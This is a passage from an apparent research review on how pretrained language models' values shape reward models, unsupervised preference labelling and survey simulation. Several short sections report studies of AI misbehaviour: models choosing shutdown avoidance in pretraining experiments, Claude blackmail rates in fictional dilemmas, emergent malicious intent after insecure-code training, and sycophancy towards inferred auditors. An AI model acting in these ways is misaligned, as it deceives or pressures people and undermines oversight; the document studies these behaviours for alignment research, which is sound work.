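Both the Gemma-based and the Llama-based models had more communion words (about relationships) than agency words (about achievement) among their ten highest-scoring tokens, but the difference was smaller for the Llama-based models. The Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

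### Tracing the gap to pretraining

All ten reward models had been through several stages of training, and the gap could have come from any of them. Christian and colleagues therefore put the same questions to two smaller language models, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, and ranked 82 agency and communion nouns by the probability each model gave them. Both the pretrained versions and the instruction-tuned versions, which had learned to follow requests, showed the same split as the reward models, including the reversal for the worst thing.

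The researchers also looked for the largest differences between the two families, without choosing the words in advance. To do this, they treated the difference between two language models as a reward. Suppose a developer starts with a model π₁ and trains it by reinforcement learning. The usual aim is a high reward without moving too far from the starting model:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₁)

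Here r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to request x. The KL divergence measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β sets how much this counts. The best possible model under this objective is

π₂(y | x) = π₁(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β · log[π₂(y | x) / π₁(y | x)] + β · log Z(x)

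The last term is the same for every answer to a request, so only β · log(π₂/π₁) affects the ranking. The formula works even if nobody trained π₂ from π₁. With Gemma as π₁ and Llama as π₂, it gives the reward that would have turned Gemma into Llama. An answer scores higher the more likely Llama is to give it relative to Gemma.

In practice, the raw ratio gives extreme scores to junk tokens that neither model would ever write. Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied it by the average of the two probabilities:

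weighted score = ½(π₁ + π₂) · log(π₂/π₁)

The effect is easy to see with invented probabilities.

| Token | Probability from Gemma (π₁) | Probability from Llama (π₂) | log(π₂/π₁) | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Freedom" | 0.02 | 0.30 | 2.71 | 0.433 |
| "Love" | 0.40 | 0.10 | −1.39 | −0.347 |
| A junk fragment | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁸ | 9.21 | 0.00000005 |

The raw ratio would make the junk fragment the main difference between these two models, but the weighted score puts it close to zero. To check the weighted score, the researchers trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy", and the score ranked all ten at the top.

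They then applied it to the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, which share about 85,500 tokens. For the question about the greatest thing ever, "Freedom" ranked first and "Love" second to last, above only a pair of asterisks used for bold type. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap mostly grew with model size.

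This makes a family-wide difference hard to doubt, but the search over the whole vocabulary used only instruction-tuned models. The evidence that the difference begins in pretraining is limited to the 82 nouns and one pair of small models.

### What preference data changes

Christian and colleagues next trained their own reward models, starting from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B. They used the same comparisons and settings for both and saved a copy of each model every 1,000 steps. In the main run, with about 77,000 comparisons, the gap was widest at the start, narrowed over the first four saved copies, and then stayed roughly constant until training ended at step 9,578.

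The two models' rankings had become more similar. In the Gemma-based model's ranking, "choice" rose while "neighbors" and "volunteers" fell. In the Llama-based model's ranking, "marriages" and "families" rose while "accuracy" and "decision" fell.

The researchers then varied the amount of training data from 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons. More data reduced the gap, but it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to mitigate it. A reward model from a third family, built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B, favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one, and its gap to the other two remained after about 100,000 comparisons. A pair of Llama- and Gemma-based reward models from other developers still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons. Those developers had deliberately preserved the original model's ability to generate text, which may have preserved its leanings too.

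The training objective helps to explain why a gap can survive so much data. For each comparison, the reward model minimises

−log σ(r(preferred answer) − r(rejected answer))

where σ is the logistic function, which turns the difference in scores into a probability. The loss depends only on the score differences within the training pairs. If few of these pairs set independence against closeness, there is little pressure on how the model scores one against the other, and it may keep much of the ordering it started with.

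An experiment with political opinions fits this explanation. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained eleven versions of the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B on survey questions that divide Democrats from Republicans. Of the answers that matched one party's majority, the Democratic share ranged from 0% to 99% across versions. The researchers then trained each version further on comparisons that favoured the two parties equally often, using direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Each version stayed close to where it had started. An extreme version returned to the middle only when a clear majority of the comparisons favoured the other party. In contrast, further training on balanced example answers removed the leaning whatever the starting point.

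Preference data therefore does not always correct inherited values. A developer who wants to correct a particular leaning has to know about it first, and may need data that counters it.

### Honest and kind remarks about a cake

A similar pattern appears in how models balance honesty against kindness. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, used short stories in which someone asks a speaker for an opinion on a cake, a poem or a presentation. Each story gives the speaker's true opinion, on a scale of one to five stars, and the model picks which of eight remarks the speaker would make. People who want to be both honest and kind about a one-star cake tend to choose an indirect remark, such as "not amazing".

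The researchers interpreted the choices with an existing psychological model of polite speech, in which the total value of a remark u is

U(u) = ω_inf · U_inf(u) + ω_soc · U_soc(u) + ω_pre · U_pre(u)

U_inf increases with how well a listener can infer the speaker's real opinion, and U_soc increases with how good the listener will think the cake was. U_pre measures how well the remark conveys the balance of honesty and kindness the speaker wants to be known for. The speaker is more likely to choose remarks with a higher weighted total, so researchers can estimate the three weights ω from a language model's choices.

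Murthy and colleagues followed these weights through eight training runs, one for each combination of two starting models (Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, both instruction-tuned), two sets of preference data, and two training methods. The weights changed most in the first quarter of training. Data that emphasized following instructions and telling the truth raised the weight on information, while data that emphasized harmlessness raised the weight on the listener's feelings. But Qwen kept a higher weight on information than Llama, and Llama kept a higher weight on presentation, whichever data or method the researchers used.

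A partial exception was the balance of honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project, which the psychological model also estimates, on a scale where 1 is pure honesty. Under DPO, this value went almost to 1 for Qwen and stayed lower for Llama. Under the other method, which uses a separate reward model, it ended near 0.7 for both. That reward model was ArmoRM, one of the six Llama-based models in Christian and colleagues' comparison. ArmoRM may have pulled both assistants towards its own balance, though the experiment wasn't designed to test this.

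### What swapping the model can't separate

Both studies show that a shared set of preferences doesn't fully determine the values that come out of training, but they provide much less evidence about why. Llama and Gemma differ in pretraining text, size, architecture and how they split text into tokens. In the controlled runs they also differed in instruction tuning. Even if the pretraining text is responsible, nobody has identified which part of it makes Llama more likely to answer "Freedom".

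The measurements are also narrow. Christian and colleagues mostly studied one-word answers, although they cite earlier searches for high-scoring answers of several tokens that found similar patterns. Single-token scores can be odd. At the end of training, the Qwen-based model's top-scoring tokens for the greatest thing ever included "help", "Learning" and a fragment of "merchantability", a word from software licences.

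The gap also doesn't show whether the models' scores reflect the distribution of their training text or a prediction of human judgment. When a pretrained model completes an answer to "What is the greatest thing ever?", it predicts what somebody would write. The scores would be the same whether Llama's training text contains more praise of freedom or the question leads Llama to predict a different kind of person.

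Comparing models also can't reveal a value that all of them share. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled documents from the training data of three open model families and classified their positions on eight policy issues, such as migration and the welfare state. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every pretraining corpus, by between 1.66 and 2.55 to 1. The positions in a model's training data had an average correlation of 0.88 with the model's own positions, and the correlation was already strong in most of the models before post-training.

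However, the pretraining corpora also correlated with one another at 0.96. A model's positions would probably match a corpus it wasn't trained on about as well as its own, so the match can't show that its own training text caused those positions. If Llama's and Gemma's corpora are as similar as these, replacing one model with the other would not remove the political slant they share.

### Changing the text and keeping the model

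Testing whether pretraining text is the cause requires changing the text and keeping everything else the same. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this with text about AI, training models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. One model learned from ordinary web text, and another from the same text with most discussion of AI removed. Two more learned from ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

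The researchers then told each pretrained model that it was an AI assistant and gave it scenarios with two possible actions. One action was misaligned but useful to the AI, such as avoiding a shutdown. The synthetic documents covered situations like some of these scenarios but not others.

| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, situations covered by the documents | Misaligned choices, other situations |
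|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

This is much stronger evidence than a correlation, although each condition had only one training run. It also shows that a small share of the text can have a large effect when it bears directly on the question. The researchers' filter for text about AI had flagged 9.3% of the ordinary pretraining data, far more than the 1% they added. But little of that text can have described an AI system considering a misaligned action and rejecting it, as many of the added documents did.

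*Story Imprinting* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers trained a pretrained model on stories about contrasting characters and then prompted it to play a new one. When the new character was dismissive and sarcastic, the model took up more of the habits of the dismissive, sarcastic characters in the stories. What a model learns from a text may therefore depend on whether the persona in the prompt resembles the people in the text. If so, the wording of the developer's question would help determine which part of the corpus shapes the reward.

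The effect of the documents about well-behaved AI lasted through ordinary post-training. With a prompt asking for a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, the model trained on them made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The effect of the documents about badly behaved AI did not last, and after post-training the model trained on those did slightly better than the one trained on ordinary text.

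Developers can also write values into the pretraining text in a more general form. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted short first-person reflections into about 10% of pretraining documents, making up 0.55% of the training text. Another AI model wrote the reflections, commenting on each document in light of a written constitution. After identical post-training, models that had seen the reflections from the start put truthfulness and justice first in moral dilemmas, whereas the others put learning and creativity first. In the larger of two experiments, which used 3 billion parameters, models that had seen the reflections from the start also chose the risky option about 18 percentage points less often than a model trained without them.

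The two studies have conflicting findings about timing. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding documents near the end of pretraining, while Minder and colleagues found that late reflections didn't change the ranking of values. They used different kinds of text and different tests, and it's unclear which difference explains the conflict.

Minder and colleagues also found that most of the improvement on the dilemmas did not appear when post-training used ordinary answers instead of ones written in the same style as the reflections. A value can therefore be present in a pretrained model without showing up in a given assistant. It could also be missing from a reward if the developer's question doesn't call up the persona that holds the value.

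### Text by and about earlier assistants

Such interventions make it harder to separate the influence of the developer's intent from that of the text distribution, and developers already use them on commercial models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes further training of Anthropic's models on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AI characters who behave admirably. This reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19% in tests built around fictional dilemmas, and the researchers report that such gains persisted through reinforcement learning. They think the blackmail occurred because, where safety training has gaps, the model falls back on what pretraining taught it to expect from an AI, much of it probably from science fiction.

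Comparison labels from a model that has been through this stage would reflect some of Anthropic's intentions as well as patterns in web text. The labels might still count as "unsupervised", since no person labelled the comparisons.

A developer's aims could also enter a corpus by accident, through the output of earlier assistants. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, counted typical assistant phrases in four sets of training text. "As an AI language model" never appears in the Pile, an older pretraining corpus, and appears 0.28 times per billion tokens in the more recent Dolma. In a collection of example dialogues for post-training, the rate is 2,664 per billion. Dolma also contains 1,415 phrases like "the chatbot said", so it describes chatbots more than it reproduces their output.

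This suggests that openly assistant-like text was rare in these corpora. Other evidence suggests that a pretrained model's idea of helpfulness comes from human sources. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a pattern of activity that marks the assistant persona in post-trained versions of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. When researchers strengthened the same pattern in the pretrained versions, the models tended to write from the perspective of helpful kinds of people. The pattern seems to become associated with being an AI later, during post-training.

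However, counting stock phrases misses assistant text that doesn't contain them, and some developers add such text on purpose. A reader commenting on *base llms refuse too*, a forum post about pretrained models that refuse harmful requests, said that Qwen2's pretraining data included instruction data and text generated by the earlier Qwen1.5. If so, the "pretrained" Qwen2 had already learned from a post-trained assistant.

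Text written by a language model can carry the model's values even when it isn't about them. Liu and colleagues used models with a political leaning to write training examples for smaller models, and left out all explicit questions of opinion. The smaller models still took on the leaning. Their training was concentrated on one teacher's output, while a web corpus would dilute the effect with much more human writing. But a developer couldn't rule out this effect by searching the corpus for political statements or the phrase "As an AI language model".

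### What this implies for rewards without human labels

Christian and colleagues ranked one-word answers from two pretrained models by probability. The next-token reward also scores answers by probability, except that Li and colleagues gave extra weight to early tokens. A next-token reward from the pretrained Llama 3.2 3B would therefore favour agency words more than one from Gemma 2 2B, at least for questions of this kind.

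ICM does not seem to have been tested directly with different pretrained models, so the conclusion for ICM is an inference. A reward model trained on ICM's labels could inherit values both from the model that supplied the labels and from the model that the developer turned into the reward model. In Christian and colleagues' experiments, the second influence weakened because both reward models learned from the same outside preferences. If Llama labels the comparisons for a Llama-based reward model and Gemma does the same for a Gemma-based one, there is no shared preference data to make their values more similar. The original gap would probably last longer and might grow, since ICM favours labels that follow a consistent pattern.

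A user might ask whether to accept a job abroad or stay near ageing parents, and get one answer that emphasises the opportunity and another that emphasises the family. If Llama's labels slightly favoured the first kind of answer and Gemma's the second, the two reward models would learn opposite preferences from the same comparisons.

The effect may be smaller in practice, because most comparisons don't set independence against closeness, and a question about which answer is more helpful may draw on a concept that the two models largely share. The agreement of at least 81% that Alizadeh and colleagues found on everyday moral claims also suggests a smaller effect. But two models that are each wrong on 19% of such claims could still disagree with each other on anywhere from 0% to 38% of them, depending on how much their mistakes overlap.

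This would be fairly simple to measure. A developer could have several pretrained models label the same comparisons, with the same question and contradiction rule, and read the cases where they disagree. The developer would need no gold labels and, unlike in many of the checks for competing features, wouldn't have to guess the feature in advance. This method would miss any leaning the models share, such as the political slant of web text.

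## Opinion surveys and the question of which people

Opinion surveys record how members of known groups answered the same question. Researchers can put that question to a model and see which group's answers the model's resemble. Having several pretrained models label the same comparisons would show where their verdicts differ, but not which people's views those verdicts reflect.

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) introduced this method in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, using 1,498 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. They compared the probabilities a model gave to the options with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. The pretrained models came closest to people with lower incomes, political moderates, and Protestants or Catholics. OpenAI's post-trained models came closer to liberal, well-educated and wealthy people,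 and one gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. Telling a model to answer as a member of a particular group improved the match only modestly.

*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) extended the comparison to other countries. By default, a post-trained model from Anthropic gave answers most like those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and parts of Europe and South America. Asking how someone from Russia would answer moved the model towards Russian opinion overall, but sometimes much too far. For example, it then gave a 73.9% probability to the answer that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable, which only about 31% of Russians chose.

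### Answering as a person and forecasting a population

A model can use what it has learned about a population, such as Russians, in two ways. In emulation, it answers as one member of that population, many times over, and the researchers add up the answers. In estimation, it directly predicts the percentage of the population that would choose each option. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emulate or Estimate?* that earlier studies got conflicting results partly because they mixed up these two tasks.

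One study tested three open models, each in a pretrained and a post-trained version, on 59 Pew economics questions from 2019. The models had to match the answers of the American public as a whole and of six groups, including Democrats, Protestants and upper-income people.

For emulation, the pretrained models continued an interview in which the participant had just said, for example, "I am a Democrat." The post-trained models were instructed to simulate such a participant. Each model wrote 100 answers per question without the survey's options in its prompt, and another language model matched each answer to an option. For estimation, the prompt included the options, and the models gave a percentage for each.

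The table shows the average error, measured by how far the model's probabilities would have to move along the ordered options to match the survey. A model that gave every option the same probability would have an error of 0.582.

| Model | Emulation, pretrained | Emulation, post-trained | Estimation, pretrained | Estimation, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.457 | 0.703 | 0.492 | 0.422 |
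| Olmo 3 7B | 0.415 | 0.573 | 0.605 | 0.603 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.443 | 0.643 | 0.460 | 0.347 |

The pretrained models were better at emulation in every comparison. The two larger post-trained models were better at estimation, and the smallest pair was about equal. Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger post-trained model that the researchers tested only on estimation, had an error of 0.267.

The pretrained models were better emulators than the post-trained models, but not very good ones. On a measure that ignores the order of the options, they still beat the post-trained models every time, but they beat a baseline that gives every option equal probability in only 11 of 21 comparisons. The post-trained models also repeated themselves more. Their answers to a question overlapped in two-word sequences 8 to 14 times as much as the pretrained models' answers did, even though the researchers had raised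 the randomness of the post-trained models' output.

Differences between groups were also too small in the pretrained models' simulated answers, at about 70% of their real size, and too large in the post-trained models' answers, at about twice their real size. If Democrats' and Republicans' real answers to a question differed by 20 percentage points, the simulated difference would typically be 14 points with a pretrained model and 40 with a post-trained one.

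The 70% may be too high, because random variation also makes groups look different. About 80 of every 100 answers from a pretrained model were usable. For a question with four equally popular options, two sets of 80 answers would differ by about 11 points on average by chance, even if the model ignored the group. If the researchers compared groups question by question, part of the measured difference is this noise.

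### Two rewards from one population

A developer who wants a reward based on what some population would say can use either task, and the rewards can differ even if the model does both perfectly. Suppose 60% of the population would prefer a flattering reply to an honest one. A perfect emulator would favour the flattering reply in 60% of its simulated verdicts. A reward model trained on many such verdicts would learn to score the flattering reply higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

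A perfect estimator would put the share of people who prefer the flattering reply at 60%. If the developer treats that number as a probability, the gap between the two replies' scores is the same 0.41. But if the developer labels every comparison with the majority's choice, the flattering reply wins every time. The training loss then keeps falling as the gap grows, so the reward model learns a much stronger preference than the population has.

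Training an assistant on the scores under the usual objective with β = 1 multiplies its odds of giving the flattering reply by the exponential of the gap, if training reaches the optimum. A gap of 0.41 multiplies the odds by 1.5, and a gap of 3 by about 20.

ICM's usual prompt combines features of both. The words "I think this Claim is" elicit one speaker's opinion, as in emulation. But ICM takes whichever label is more probable, so if 60% of the speakers a model might simulate would say True, the label is True. The minority's view disappears from the labels, as it does when a developer uses majority votes.

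A developer could instead ask the model whether most people in some population would find answer A more helpful, which is a question of fact rather than value. Even if neither a blunt nor a gentle correction is really better, most Canadians may prefer one of them, and a direct translator could report which. The developer would still have to decide whether the opinion of most Canadians is a good standard for an assistant.

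The errors that Grief-Albert and colleagues measured would affect these rewards too. If a developer had a pretrained model answer as members of a particular group, the resulting reward would probably be too close to everyone else's preferences. A reward from a post-trained model might caricature the group's preferences. A large post-trained model can forecast the group's answers more accurately, but it has already learned from its developer's preferences, an influence that unsupervised elicitation is partly meant to avoid.

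### What post-training does to predictions of people

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) report in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* that post-training also makes models worse at predicting how people behave in psychology experiments. They assembled records of hundreds of experiments with 208,021 participants and nearly 26 million responses. In one experiment, people saw strings such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" and pressed a key to indicate whether each was an English word. The researchers measured how much probability a model gave to each participant's actual response.

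Pretrained models did better than their post-trained versions in almost every direct comparison. The average gap was small, with a Cohen's d of 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for those trained to reason step by step. But the gap grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 models to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while Qwen's pretrained models kept improving.

Post-trained models may be more certain, and so give too little probability to less common responses, but that can't be the whole explanation. If it were, their most probable response would still be right as often as before, and Binz and colleagues found that it wasn't.

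This is only indirect evidence about values, since recognising a word has little to do with what someone considers good conduct. Further training also doesn't always have this effect. Centaur, a model trained on an earlier collection of human responses, predicted people's behaviour in new tasks better than its starting model (d = 0.28). The loss seems to come from training models to be useful assistants, which often means giving a better answer than a typical person would.

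Binz and colleagues also gave the models details about each participant, including age, nationality and education where available. This made almost no difference, with effects between −0.02 and 0.02 for both pretrained and post-trained models. A short description may help a model predict a group's average answer, but these results give little reason to expect that it would help the model predict a particular user's answer well.

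### ICM for a named group

*Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, by Mahbub, Pei and Feng, is the most direct study of which people's views ICM reflects. The researchers had a pretrained model, Llama 3.1 70B, label claims such as "The majority of people from Brazil would answer this question as: 'Should'". Labeling such a claim means predicting how a population would answer, which is closer to estimation than to emulation. The chat version of the same model then received the labeled claims as examples and answered new survey questions for the same country or political party. The researchers tested 13 countries and three American political affiliations, and counted each group's most common survey answer as correct.

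| Examples in the prompt | Country opinions | US party opinions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.9% | 69.5% |
| ICM labels | 71.7% | 81.9% |
| Gold labels | 71.2% | 81.0% |

As in Wen and colleagues' tests, label sets as accurate as ICM's but less coherent led to worse answers on both surveys. The paper's text puts the loss at roughly eight points and describes the country result as no better than having no examples. However, its detailed breakdown gives 67.0% for countries, a loss of about five points and still some way above the 63.9% scored with no examples.

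One explanation for the loss is that coherent labels describe someone who could exist. A model given labels that a devout rural voter might choose can infer that voter's other opinions. Scattered errors make that inference harder. But if ICM's errors are also consistent with one another, the labels could describe a believable Brazilian whose opinions differ from those of most Brazilians.

The averages combine groups with very different results. The ICM labels raised accuracy considerably for Turkey and Jordan but not significantly for Nigeria or Russia, and accuracy for Brazil fell. Accuracy rose significantly for Democrats and Republicans but not for Independents, perhaps because Independents share fewer opinions with each other.

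The accuracy of the labels doesn't explain which countries gained. ICM's labels were 78.9% accurate for Jordan, which gained, and 79.4% accurate for Russia, which did not. The researchers suggest the method works less well for populations poorly represented in the pretraining text. That is plausible for Nigeria, but Britain was also among the three countries with the lowest accuracy, even though there is plenty of British writing in English.

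Model size also matters. The researchers repeated the experiment with six models on four datasets, including the two surveys. ICM labels beat equally accurate but less coherent labels in 23 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset. On country opinions, however, only the largest model did as well with ICM labels as with gold labels. Most of the others recovered about half to two thirds of the improvement that gold labels gave. The smallest Olmo model did worse with ICM labels than with no examples on three of the four datasets.

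These results show that ICM can find a named group's usual answers without any labels from that group, at least with a capable model, but not that it can represent the range of opinion within the group. If 55% of a country chose the most common answer to every question, labels that always matched that answer would still disagree with a randomly chosen citizen 45% of the time. The researchers used the labels only as examples in a prompt, not to train a reward model.

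### Four answers where the model is least sure

To choose the four human labels per country that improved accuracy for Nigeria, Indonesia and Britain, the researchers first ran ICM on all the questions and picked the one whose label was hardest to predict from the others. They fixed that label to the correct answer and ran ICM again, so that the remaining labels had to fit with it. They did this once in each of four divisions of the data. They describe the experiment as a simulation, and the human labels appear to be the majority answers already in the survey.

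They compared this with two other ways of choosing the four questions. The table shows the final accuracy on new questions.

| How the researchers chose the questions | Britain | Indonesia | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels ICM was least sure of | 76% | 61% | 70% |
| Predictions the prompted model was least sure of | 72% | 54% | 37% |
| At random | 61% | 54% | 42% |

The size of Nigeria's improvement is uncertain. The paper describes a jump of more than 30 points from a roughly even starting point, but that would put the final accuracy above 80%, not at 70%. A chart in the paper gives the gain as 33%. If that is a relative increase, accuracy rose by about 17 points, from roughly 53% to 70%. If it is in percentage points, accuracy started at 37%.

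Either gain would be large for so few labels, but it is easier to understand if one answer can change what sort of person the labels describe. For example, learning that most Nigerians gave a particular answer about religion might change the model's predictions on family, law and government. A random question is less likely to do this, because the model would often have labelled it correctly anyway.

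The result needs to be replicated, though, because all the searches used the same random seed, and an ICM search can end with quite different labels depending on where it starts. Four correct labels on randomly chosen questions left Nigeria at 42%, so adding correct labels didn't reliably produce good predictions. There was no statistically significant change for the other ten countries.

### Who answers when nobody is named

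Wen and colleagues' question about which response is "more helpful, harmless, and honest" doesn't mention a country, a party or any other group. A pretrained model must still give some probability to True, and that probability depends on who the model predicts is speaking. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, describe a pretrained model as a mixture of possible speakers. Applied to a verdict, their formula becomes

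P(verdict | prompt) = Σ P(verdict | prompt, speaker) · P(speaker | prompt)

The sum includes the verdict of every speaker who might have written the text, weighted by how likely that speaker is given the prompt.

An invented example shows what this could mean for ICM. Suppose 30% of the likely speakers prefer the blunter of two answers 90% of the time, and the other 70% prefer the gentler answer 80% of the time. With no examples in the prompt, the probability that the blunter answer wins is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 0.41, so the model would label the gentler answer as better.

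If the prompt already contains three comparisons labelled in favour of the blunter answer, there is a 97.5% probability that the speaker is a frank reader, and the probability that the next label also favours the blunter answer rises to 88%. In a long list of labels that all favour bluntness, each label would have a probability close to 90% given the others, compared with close to 80% in a list that always favours gentleness. ICM would therefore score the frank readers' labels higher even though frank readers are the minority, as with the mayonnaise eaters, so the score can favour a speaker whom the developer never named.

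Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Post-training then refines one of them, the Assistant, with each training example serving as evidence about what the Assistant is like. On this account, when a prompt doesn't specify whose judgment to give, a post-trained model would give the Assistant's, while a pretrained model would give that of whoever seems to be speaking.

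Some of their evidence comes from training that has unexpectedly broad effects. A model trained to put security flaws in code, without any request for them, may start to express a wish to harm people. This doesn't happen when the training requests explicitly ask for insecure code. The code is the same in both cases, but only unrequested flaws suggest a malicious character.

Researchers also tested whether the Assistant's preferences show up when the model writes the user's side of a conversation. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was flipping a coin to choose between a probability puzzle (heads) and writing a program to help poison a city's water supply (tails). The model continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, the post-trained model usually favoured the outcome that led to the task Claude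 prefers, whereas the pretrained version gave each outcome a probability of about 50%.

This suggests the pretrained model had no hidden Assistant whose preferences influenced everything it wrote. If the same is true of ICM's prompts, the labels depend on the speaker the prompt suggests. But the coin test can't identify that speaker, because a coin flip doesn't depend on anyone's values.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how completely their account explains the behaviour of AI assistants. Grief-Albert and colleagues apply it to their own results, suggesting that a post-trained model asked to be a Republican may produce the Assistant's impression of one, which would explain the exaggerated differences between groups. They also mention the simpler possibility that post-training makes a model's output less varied without involving personas, and their experiments don't distinguish between the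 two explanations.

Judgments of everyday text give more direct evidence about the default speaker. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) had 11 pretrained and 12 post-trained models rate the politeness of emails, the intimacy of tweets and the offensiveness of Reddit comments. They compared these ratings with those of human annotators of known gender, age, race and education. When no group was named, the models generally matched White annotators better than Black or Asian ones, and annotators with a college degree better than those with less education. The models matched men and women about equally well.

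The racial gap was larger in the pretrained models. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, they were on average 0.089 closer to White annotators than to Black ones, compared with 0.047 for the post-trained models. A gap of 0.089 equals moving more than a third of the probability by one step on the five-point rating scale. The gap shrank when the researchers allowed for differences in the number of annotators, but most pretrained models remained closer to White annotators. Using a pretrained model therefore doesn't make the judge neutral.

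The default speaker also seems to vary with the question. On Pew's questions, the pretrained models that Santurkar and colleagues tested were closest to people with lower incomes, while the models tested on these emails and comments were closest to college-educated annotators. The studies used different models, but the mixture account would predict such a difference, because questions about national politics and workplace emails appear in different kinds of text, by different writers.

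On average, naming a group brought the pretrained models closer to that group, for every group tested. But naming Black annotators, Asian annotators or women moved the post-trained models further from them, especially in judgments of offensiveness. Black annotators rated comments 0.052 higher than the average annotator on a scale from 0 to 1, but naming them raised the post-trained models' ratings by 0.080.

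The pretrained models may have improved without capturing each group's views. They had overestimated offensiveness, and naming most groups lowered their ratings. For White annotators, the models' ratings fell by 0.070, although these annotators' own ratings were only 0.018 below the average. For Black annotators, the models' ratings rose by 0.005, a tenth of the real difference. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that naming a group tends to push all the ratings in one direction, which helps when human ratings in general happen to lie in that direction.

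Cues about who is asking can also change a model's answers. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) reports a small test with six models and 30 strongly partisan survey questions. Introducing the person asking as an ordinary American, a student or a retiree changed the answers only slightly. A cue that the person was conservative moved the answers away from Democrats' answers about 13 times as far as the largest of these changes. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the distance from Democrats' answers rose from 0.26 to 0.68.

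The requests in an assistant's training comparisons can include details about the user, such as their church, job or views on gun control. If the model judges answers by the preferences these details suggest, the reward won't reflect the values of any single population. It will favour answers that please a conservative in one comparison and a liberal in another, even though the developer asks the model the same question in both.

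## Assistants trained on such rewards

Users encounter a reward model's scores only through the assistant trained on them, and training can turn a slight bias in the labels into a strong habit. Studying the assistant's behavior can therefore reveal things about the reward that measuring the labels' accuracy can't.

### The Claude 4 Sonnet experiment

Wen and colleagues trained an assistant at commercial scale using Claude 4 Sonnet, Anthropic's 2025 model. The pretrained version labelled 5,000 comparisons by which answer was "more helpful, harmless, and honest", using the variant of ICM that replaces the long prompt with fine-tuning. The researchers trained the same pretrained model on those labels to make a reward model, then used its scores to train the assistant over 250,000 episodes of reinforcement learning. They trained a second assistant the same way, but with a reward model built on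 production-grade human labels.

The two assistants had about the same average score. The unsupervised one learned faster and ended up with higher scores on chat and safety, while the other ended up with higher scores on maths and code.

The scores came from the reward model Anthropic built for Claude 4 Opus, so they measure how close each assistant came to the company's existing standard. The scores are useful evidence about the developer's intent, since labels based on a very different idea of helpfulness would presumably have led to low scores. But any mistake in the standard would also affect the comparison. For example, if Opus's reward model slightly favours flattery, an assistant that flatters more gets a better chat score.

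Mistakes of this kind are common in reward models. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tests them on pairs of answers that isolate one suspect feature at a time. The models' preferences conflicted with those of most human raters in 39.4% of evaluations. The rate on ordinary comparisons is probably lower, because the researchers designed these pairs to expose such conflicts.

The judge and the unsupervised labels both came from Claude models. Christian and colleagues found that reward models keep some leanings of the pretrained models they are built on, so the good scores on chat and safety may partly reflect leanings that the judge and the labels share. Scores from a panel of people, or from a judge built on another company's model, would help settle this.

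An earlier version of the experiment used smaller models and only 20,000 episodes. The judge, the reward model behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rated the unsupervised assistant above the human-supervised one 60% of the time. It rated the released Claude 3.5 Haiku above the same human-supervised assistant 92% of the time. Wen and colleagues attribute Haiku's lead to much longer training on far more data, with a better-matched reward model.

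### Where human labels still help

Wen and colleagues also tested their reward models directly on RewardBench, a public benchmark that measures how often a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher score. The table shows the average accuracy of the reward models trained on ICM's labels.

| Pretrained model | 512 comparisons | 5,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.63 | 0.69 |
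| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.74 | 0.79 |

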